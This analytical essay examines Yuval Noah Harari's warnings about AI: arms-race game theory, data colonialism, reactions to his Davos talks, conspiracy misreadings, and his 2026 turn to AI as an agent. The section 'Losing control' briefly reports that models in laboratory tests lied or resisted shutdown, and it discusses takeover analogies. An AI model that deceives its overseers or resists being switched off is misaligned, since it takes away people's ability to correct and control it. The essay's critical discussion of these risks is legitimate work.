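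Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the technology endangers its owner too. A state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back as well, since 3 is more than 2. A state that expects its rival to race still races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. With the original numbers, racing was worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is more than 3*p* whatever the value of *p*.

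Harari's beliefs fit the case in which racing alone is worth 2. He said that humanity loses whoever wins, which would make a solitary lead worth little. But he also told Axios that AI differs from nuclear weapons because everyone understands the downside of launching a missile, while countries and companies will believe that they gain by deploying AI first. Leaders who believe this are in the prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they are right about the technology. Harari mostly appealed for trust, but by his own reasoning somebody has to convince leaders of the danger to themselves before trust can help.

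Harari's remedy was shared rules, but his World Cup analogy leaves out the referee. A footballer who scores with his hand usually has the goal disallowed in public, whereas a laboratory can train a forbidden model in private and keep whatever lead it gains. Penalties could help in principle, since any penalty above 1 for racing alone in the table would make restraint the better choice when the other side also shows restraint. But inspectors would have to catch the racer first, and Harari named none in the talk. He told Axios that "nothing is really inevitable", since the Cold War had threatened nuclear Armageddon and ended peacefully. He credited this to America's success in persuading enough people that it had everyone's interests at heart. His explanation omits the satellites and on-site inspections that let each side count the other's missiles without having to trust it.

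Some researchers object to the phrase "AI arms race". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is risky even if nobody is yet racing, because it makes rivals more suspicious and cooperation harder. In the example, if racing alone is worth 2, a minister who hears that everyone else has started will lower his estimate of *p*, and he will race too once it drops below one half. Harari told a hall full of ministers that the race was already under way. He meant it as a warning, but it could have made them more likely to race.

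The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that "arms race" was the wrong label. Scholars usually use the term for rivals that raise their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and he judged military spending on AI too small to qualify. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But he feared that armed forces would cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind, so his objection does not undermine most of Harari's reasoning.

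The United States and China have since begun to talk about rules. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

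The incident channel may be more useful than the warmer language. If an AI system causes an accident, a government that gets a quick explanation is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack or for proof that its rival has stopped holding back. The promise about military decisions would matter more if anyone could check it, but so far neither side has even published a text.

Governments have moved a little further on killer robots, an example Harari himself used. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a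 nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Harari was right that countries can agree to write rules while they compete, but the states with the most to gain from racing want weak rules.

### Two kinds of data colony

Harari described two ways a country could become a data colony. The first is economic. If textiles or cars become cheaper to make in California than in Mexico, Mexico would lose the factories that its lower wages had attracted, and the wealth would collect in a few high-tech hubs. The second is political, and would happen if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical history, love affairs and corrupt dealings of every politician, judge and journalist in a country. Harari said that with enough data "you don't need to send soldiers", and asked whether such a country would still be independent.

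The economic route is a claim about automation that has little to do with data, and it is missing a step. If robots do the sewing, Mexico no longer has the advantage of lower wages, but California doesn't gain one, and land is cheaper in Mexico. The factory might well stay where it is. The money would leave, though, because the Mexican workers' wages would become payments to whoever owns the robots and the software. That is still a form of dependence, and a serious one for a government that relies on taxing wages, but it could happen without any personal records going abroad.

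The political route to becoming a data colony extends the hacking of individuals to a whole governing class, using data about them. A breach that the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015 was a partial test. Intruders, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Such records cover debts, drug use and mental health. The United States did not become a colony, but it is a superpower that can retaliate, and a small country might have far fewer options. Blackmail also works best on a few people at a time, because if a foreign power threatened every judge at once, the judges would soon tell each other.

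The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2019) use the term differently. *Colonized by Data* defines data colonialism as an emerging order "for the appropriation of human life", in which companies continuously extract data from what people do and profit from it. Couldry and Mejias build on Shoshana Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism, meaning business models that profit from monitoring and influencing users' behaviour, but think the right comparison is with 500 years of colonial history. For example, they compare an old version of the terms of service for Google's Chrome browser to the *requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquistadors read out in Spanish outside villages where nobody understood it. The Chrome terms gave Google a perpetual licence to whatever users posted, and almost nobody read them before clicking "accept".

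Couldry and Mejias argue that companies dispossess people as the conquistadors did, though they do not claim that the companies are as violent. They recognise an inequality between countries that supply data and countries that extract it, but they also find extraction inside the rich countries, for example in an Amazon warehouse that tracks its staff. Harari applies the idea of colonisation to countries, while they apply it to people, so the two senses call for different remedies. If Mexico required all Mexican data to stay with Mexican companies, that would largely close Harari's political route. But a Mexican warehouse worker whose boss times every movement would be just as colonised as before in Couldry and Mejias's sense.

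Since 2020, AI has become far easier to get than Harari's forecast suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. The price of 10,000 questions had fallen from $3,000 to $4, which a Mexican textile company can afford. But a country can still become dependent on cheap imports. In the nineteenth century, which Harari uses as a comparison, Indians could buy cheap cloth from Lancashire, and that cloth helped to ruin Indian weavers.

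Chinese companies have gone further by giving some models away. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model. A month later the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A health ministry can run such a model on its own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the country and Moonshot cannot switch the model off. This is the best answer so far to the political route. But the ministry still needs chips and data centres, which few countries make or own in quantity, and it has no say in whether the next model will be free. For example, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

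## How the talks were received, and how Harari's warning changed by 2026

In the week of his 2020 speech, Harari shared a Davos stage with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist the year before. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked them what was at stake in the technology race between the US and China. Harari talked about data colonies and the hacking of human beings, and Ren answered that technology is good.

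Ren's reasons were historical, according to the transcript in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020). He said people had feared textile machines, steamships and trains, but those fears disappeared as industrial society developed. When he was seven or eight, everyone was afraid of the atomic bomb, but atomic technology later provided electricity and radiation therapy. He argued that most people want a good life, so they use new technology to their benefit. He also said Huawei worked only on "weak AI", which needs clear rules and complete information. If AI cost people their jobs, he said, governments could share out the extra wealth it created.

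The Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent than Ren suggested, because it took so long to turn out well. Harari had said in 2015 that a century or more of revolutions and wars passed before people even started to have ideas about what to do with the new urban working class. Weavers who lost their living in 1820 did not benefit from the better wages their great-grandchildren earned. The nuclear bomb is also an awkward example for Ren because, as Harari replied, countries had recognised a common threat and agreed on rules to prevent the worst. Fear was therefore partly responsible for the safety that Ren cited as a reason not to panic.

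The World Economic Forum reported "two starkly different views", a slight exaggeration. Like Harari, Ren wanted rules on what scientists may research, and Harari agreed with him that people were unlikely to merge with computers in the next 20 or 30 years. They differed most when Harari asked whether Huawei, Facebook or a government could already know millions of people better than they know themselves. When Minton Beddoes put the question to Ren, he said he would not dismiss Harari's imagination, and then talked about remote-controlled mining.

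The Forum readily promoted Harari's speech, even though it attacked the Forum's guests. It published the speech as a "blistering warning to Davos" and listed it first under "Most shared" in a newsletter reproduced by Owen (2020) in *Top Davos stories; what we know about future jobs; education 4.0*. The newsletter also included items on what Google's chief executive expected from AI and which books Microsoft's chief executive had discussed. *Day Four at Davos* (2020), a report from the meeting by the Canadian bank RBC, discussed the speech as part of a broader account of America, China and Europe drifting apart.

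### Why executives welcomed a critic

Technology executives had been courting Harari for some time by then. Nellie Bowles followed him around Silicon Valley in the autumn of 2018 for a profile in the New York Times (2018). Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, threw him a dinner party, and Bill Gates reviewed his new book. X, the secretive research division of Google's parent company Alphabet, invited him to speak to its staff. An Alphabet press officer later tried to keep the visit out of the article.

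Harari was uneasy about all this. "One possibility is that my message is not threatening to them," he told Bowles. His rule of thumb from history was that a thinker whom the elites coddle cannot really want to frighten them, and may become their "intellectual entertainment". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was also puzzled, because Harari's argument undermines the advertising business that pays for many of these companies' products.

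In Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware*, John Battelle, who had spent nearly three decades in the technology industry, suggested why Silicon Valley loves Harari. Harari predicts a tiny ruling class and a large useless one, and Battelle wrote that everybody in the Valley expects to be in the ruling class, which is mathematically impossible. Harari challenged the same assumption at Davos in 2020, when he warned the powerful that a surveillance state would watch them most closely.

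Ian Parker (2020), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Really Big Picture*, gave a more practical explanation. He thought executives would rather think about the distant future than rewrite their privacy policies. Harari made this easy for them by ending his talks with what Parker called a "policy shrug". When Parker asked how politicians should respond to the threats, Harari said he didn't know and doubted he would find out even if he spent three years in a cave reading and meditating. He also said he was not trying to be a threat to technology entrepreneurs. He regarded some of the harm done by a company like Facebook as bugs that good engineers were trying to fix.

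Parker's explanation fits the speeches better than Battelle's. In 2020 Harari named companies including Facebook, Google, Netflix and Amazon, but he asked nothing of them. His remedy was agreement between nations, which is the responsibility of governments, not executives. Executives could therefore applaud a speech about the middle of the century without committing their companies to anything that would lose them money, such as no longer tracking users.

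Some of the admiration was personal. Harari meditates two hours a day and carried no phone, and Hastings told Bowles, "We see in him who we wish we were." In The Atlantic's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), the historian Daniel Immerwahr recalls that Jeff Bezos testified to Congress by video in 2020 in front of nearly bare bookshelves. Viewers could make out six titles on one shelf, two of them Harari's. In January of that year, Harari had cited Bezos's phone as a warning to the rich. In the essay, also published as *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, Immerwahr calls Harari "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be" for searching libraries for patterns and reducing history to bullet points.

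### Does he make the future sound settled?

Darshana Narayanan, the neuroscientist who disputed that any device could read a person's anger from a pulse, also accused Harari in Current Affairs of doing surveillance companies a favour. A firm that sells targeted advertising or software for screening job applicants wants its customers to believe its algorithms know people better than people know themselves, and Harari tells very large audiences that this is true or soon will be.

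Narayanan thought Harari also hid the human choices behind people's loss of autonomy. In *Homo Deus* he describes "Dataism", the belief that organisms are data processors and that better processors will replace us. He attributes the belief to other people, but adds that it has already conquered most of the scientific establishment. Narayanan checked the footnote and found four books, three of them by non-scientists. In her view, people are losing their autonomy because of surveillance capitalism, which Google invented and Facebook perfected, and they can fight it because people created it. She remarked that Shoshana Zuboff, who named surveillance capitalism, is not popular in Silicon Valley.

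Harari had given a partial answer two years earlier, when he said in his 2020 speech that "technology is never deterministic." In the session with Ren, he told an audience member that engineers could build an AI that watches for government corruption, or an "anti-virus for the mind" that warns people when somebody is trying to manipulate them.

This answers the charge that he thinks the future is fixed, but it does not answer most of Narayanan's complaint. Harari thinks we can still choose how to use the technology, but he is certain of its power, and says in the same speech that some companies and governments will soon be able to hack everyone. Narayanan doubts that the technology is that powerful. If an advertising algorithm works less well than the company's salespeople claim, a famous critic's warnings about its power are good publicity, even if he often adds that we might use it wisely.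 The choices he mentions are also very large, such as between fascism and liberal democracy, while she is concerned with decisions that particular companies made about 20 years ago and that a parliament could reverse next year. For example, a parliament could ban the sale of people's location data without a global agreement.

Parker reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker pressed Harari on a similar point in Kyiv in September 2019. Pinker said that governments could have put a camera in every room decades ago, but Western governments didn't, partly because they had little interest in it and partly because citizens would have resisted. Harari replied with his argument about the KGB, that AI removes the old limit on how much a state can watch. He is right about the limit, but even unwatched cameras would have frightened people, and democracies didn't install those either, so something besides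 that limit must have restrained them.

*Current Affairs* is a left-wing magazine, but the libertarian magazine *Reason* made much the same complaint about *Nexus*, Harari's 2024 book on information and AI. Its review, *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, says that Harari "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency". Narayanan also called the fear of very powerful AI a false crisis, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that algorithms with cognitive autonomy were science fiction for the foreseeable future. Four years later, companies sell AI agents that work for hours without supervision. That makes her general suspicion that Harari exaggerates what AI can do harder to share, though her argument about surveillance companies doesn't depend on that forecast.

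### How a warning became an alleged plan

Other people accused Harari and his hosts of wanting the future he described. Most of these accusations are part of the Great Reset theory, an unfounded belief that elites used the Covid pandemic to dismantle personal freedoms and establish a one-world government. The theory is named after a recovery programme that the World Economic Forum announced in June 2020.

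In early 2022 the YouTube comedian JP Sears posted a video about the Forum's founder called "Is Klaus Schwab the Most Dangerous Man in the World?" Sears used clips of Harari, mostly from the 2018 Davos talk, and called him a reptile with a plan to dominate the population by hacking organisms. Logically Facts' *False* (2022) compared the clips with the full speech. Harari had said that digital dictatorships might arise "if we are not careful", using "we" to mean humanity. Sears presented the "we" as the Forum, which made a remark about what humans are learning to do sound like a confession of the Forum's plans.

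Another popular clip came from outside Davos. In November 2023 an Instagram video introduced Harari as "the lead adviser to the World Economic Forum" and showed him recommending drugs and computer games for people who are "meaningless, worthless". Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, traced the words to a March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by the online magazine Edge. Kahneman had asked about the social effects of mass unemployment. Harari said that he had no solution and that the great question of the coming decades would be "what to do with all these useless people". He offered drugs and games as "just a wild guess", and said that this was already happening.

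Harari was not the Forum's adviser either. A Forum spokesperson told Reuters in December 2022 that his biography on its website meant only that he had attended an event, and in June 2023 another told *USA Today* that he was neither an adviser nor an employee. *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* (Summers, 2023) cites both statements in checking a story that a senior Forum official wanted AI to rewrite the Bible. Harari had said in an interview that AI "can even write a new Bible", as an example of what a printing press cannot do.

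Harari's wording is still open to criticism. In August 2022 he said in a TED interview that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population", because the future now depends on technologies like AI and bioengineering, to which most people contribute nothing except perhaps their data. The Irish news site The Journal found that he went on to call such scenarios dystopian and suggested paying people to raise children or build communities. It was misleading to present the sentence as his wish, because he was voicing the outlook of an economic system he feared. But he said "we" without making clear that the view wasn't his, and listeners shouldn't have had to wait several minutes to find out.

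He had avoided this in the 2020 speech by saying whose point of view the word "useless" expressed. The 2022 sentence also greatly understates how much of the population contributes to AI. AI depends on electricity, factories and mines, and the people who work in them need food and nurses.

### The return to Davos

When Harari returned to Davos in January 2026, he warned about AI itself, whereas in 2020 he had seen the danger mainly in the people who owned the data and the machines. In the 2020 talk he said that "far more primitive AI" than robots rebelling against humans would be enough to upset the global balance. In 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that the most important thing to know about AI is that it is an agent and not a tool. He compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or murder someone,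 and said that it can also lie and invent new kinds of knives.

He argued that AI will gain power through language. Humans conquered the world because words let thousands of strangers cooperate, for instance when an ideology or religion persuades them to form an army. If thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. He concluded that AI will take over anything made of words, including law, books and religion. Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and an AI, unlike any rabbi, can remember all of them.

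He then compared AIs to immigrants who travel at the speed of light, take jobs, change the culture and are loyal to a company or government abroad, most probably in China or the US. He asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue. Companies, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India already have this status, but humans make decisions on their behalf, whereas an AI could manage its own bank account. If the US recognised millions of AIs as persons and they started companies, every other country would have to let those companies operate there or cut itself off from part of the American economy.

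Harari's argument is weakest where it moves from skill with words to power over whatever is made of them. A court's judgment binds people because the state appointed the judge, even if someone else could have written it better. The Responsa Project, a searchable database of rabbinic literature that Israeli computer scientists began in the 1960s, holds more text than any rabbi can memorise, yet rabbis consult it without treating it as an authority. An AI that interprets the texts is a more serious rival than a database, but somebody would still have to grant it authority. Because a parliament can refuse to do so, Harari's legal question is better than the prediction that leads up to it.

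Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who heads the University of Oxford, chaired the session and agreed with much of what Harari said, but she doubted that people would stop valuing human work once machines did it better. She said a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress us less than Bolt does, because we care about the struggle and suffering behind the achievement. She also said she would value Harari's next book more than one by an AI. Harari asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with no story but better advice.

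Each of them had picked an example that suited their argument. Spectators watch Bolt because they want to see him run, while investors want the money. Novels are probably more like the 100 metres and tax advice more like the investment, but some of what Harari assigned to machines falls in between. A defendant, for example, wants the right verdict but may also want it to come from another human being. Tracey's objection therefore limits Harari's claim about "everything made of words" but doesn't refute it for finance, one of his main worries.

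She also asked how universities could keep students thinking when many arrive already relying too much on ChatGPT. Harari told her that "at the present moment, we still think better", according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). This partly conflicts with his claim minutes earlier that AI already thinks better than many of us, though he had limited that claim to putting words in order.

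Harari had been moving towards this position for some years. In 2020 he warned about hacking the human body. After ChatGPT appeared, he applied the word "hacked" to language in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation* (2023). By 2024 he was calling AI "an alien agent" in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He kept some fears from the old speech, including dependence on two countries and a financial system that no human understands.

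The role of feelings in Harari's warning also changed. In 2020 he presented them as people's weak spot, because a bracelet could detect the anger behind a smile. In the 2026 talk he said there was no evidence that AIs feel anything, and that humanity's place might depend on how much we value feelings and wisdom that words cannot express. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can measure fear without being afraid. But the 2020 warning gives people a reason to hide the same feelings that, in his 2026 account, they should build their identity on.

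### Losing control

In July 2026 Harari explained the difference between a tool and an agent to Antonio Jiménez Barca of El País, in *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath*. He said a tool can be dangerous but makes no decisions, whereas a drone with AI could decide which of two buildings to hit, and an AI weapon could invent another weapon. His example of machine invention was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world Go champion in 2016 with a new way of playing. But AlphaGo won four years before he called the AI he was discussing "far more primitive", so it is unlikely to have changed his mind, and language models are a more likely cause.

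His distinction also conflates choosing how to pursue a goal with choosing the goal itself. AlphaGo chose moves that nobody foresaw, but it did not choose to play Go, and a drone that picks a building is still carrying out a mission that someone gave it. An AI that chose its own goals would be much less like a knife than either of these. Harari thinks this has begun, and told Davos that AI agents had shown they can acquire the will to survive. In laboratory tests, some models have lied or resisted being switched off. They might do that only because they cannot finish their task once they are off, though the resistance would still be a problem for anyone trying to stop them.

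Harari told the Davos audience a legend about how the Anglo-Saxons took Britain. A British king hired them to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, saw that their employers were rich, weak and disunited, and took over. Harari said that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but not with AI. But the mercenaries were men who could want land before anyone hired them. Whether an AI wants anything comparable depends on how its makers trained it, so the story illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is.

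By August Harari was giving dates for his predictions. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* that we could cross some critical thresholds by 2028. He also agreed with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years and that AIs will take control of the financial system. In 2020 he had predicted that no human would understand finance in a couple of decades, which would be about 2040, so his timetable on this point has shortened only slightly.

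Harari does not think it is too late. "Right now, we are still in control," he told the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October, in a conversation that appears in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He wanted people to keep using existing AI in medicine and transport but not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, in history or in evolution, and gave the example that "chickens don't control humans."

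This is false as a universal rule. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* has no brain, yet it makes infected rats less afraid of cats, in which it breeds. But the parasite evolved this ability over a very long time and controls only a little of what the rat does, so it gives no reason to expect that people could manage a superintelligence. Harari's case for not racing depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has shown how to manage one.

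This is at least a policy. Parker could not get Harari to offer one in 2019, when Harari said his team was very careful about endorsing any petition. In March 2023, however, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Harari has also become harsher about technology companies. In 2018 he told Bowles that their leaders were generally good people and "not Attila the Hun". In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview by Nicola Abé, he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The headline of another interview, Abé (2026), *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes*, has him saying that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big technology companies. This partly answers Narayanan's complaint, because it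 blames people who could act differently. But his image of a knife that decides for itself weakens that answer by drawing attention away from whoever made the knife.

The companies still invite Harari. In November 2026 Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published *On the Eve of Abundance*, a conversation between him and Mustafa Suleyman, who had set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft the year before.
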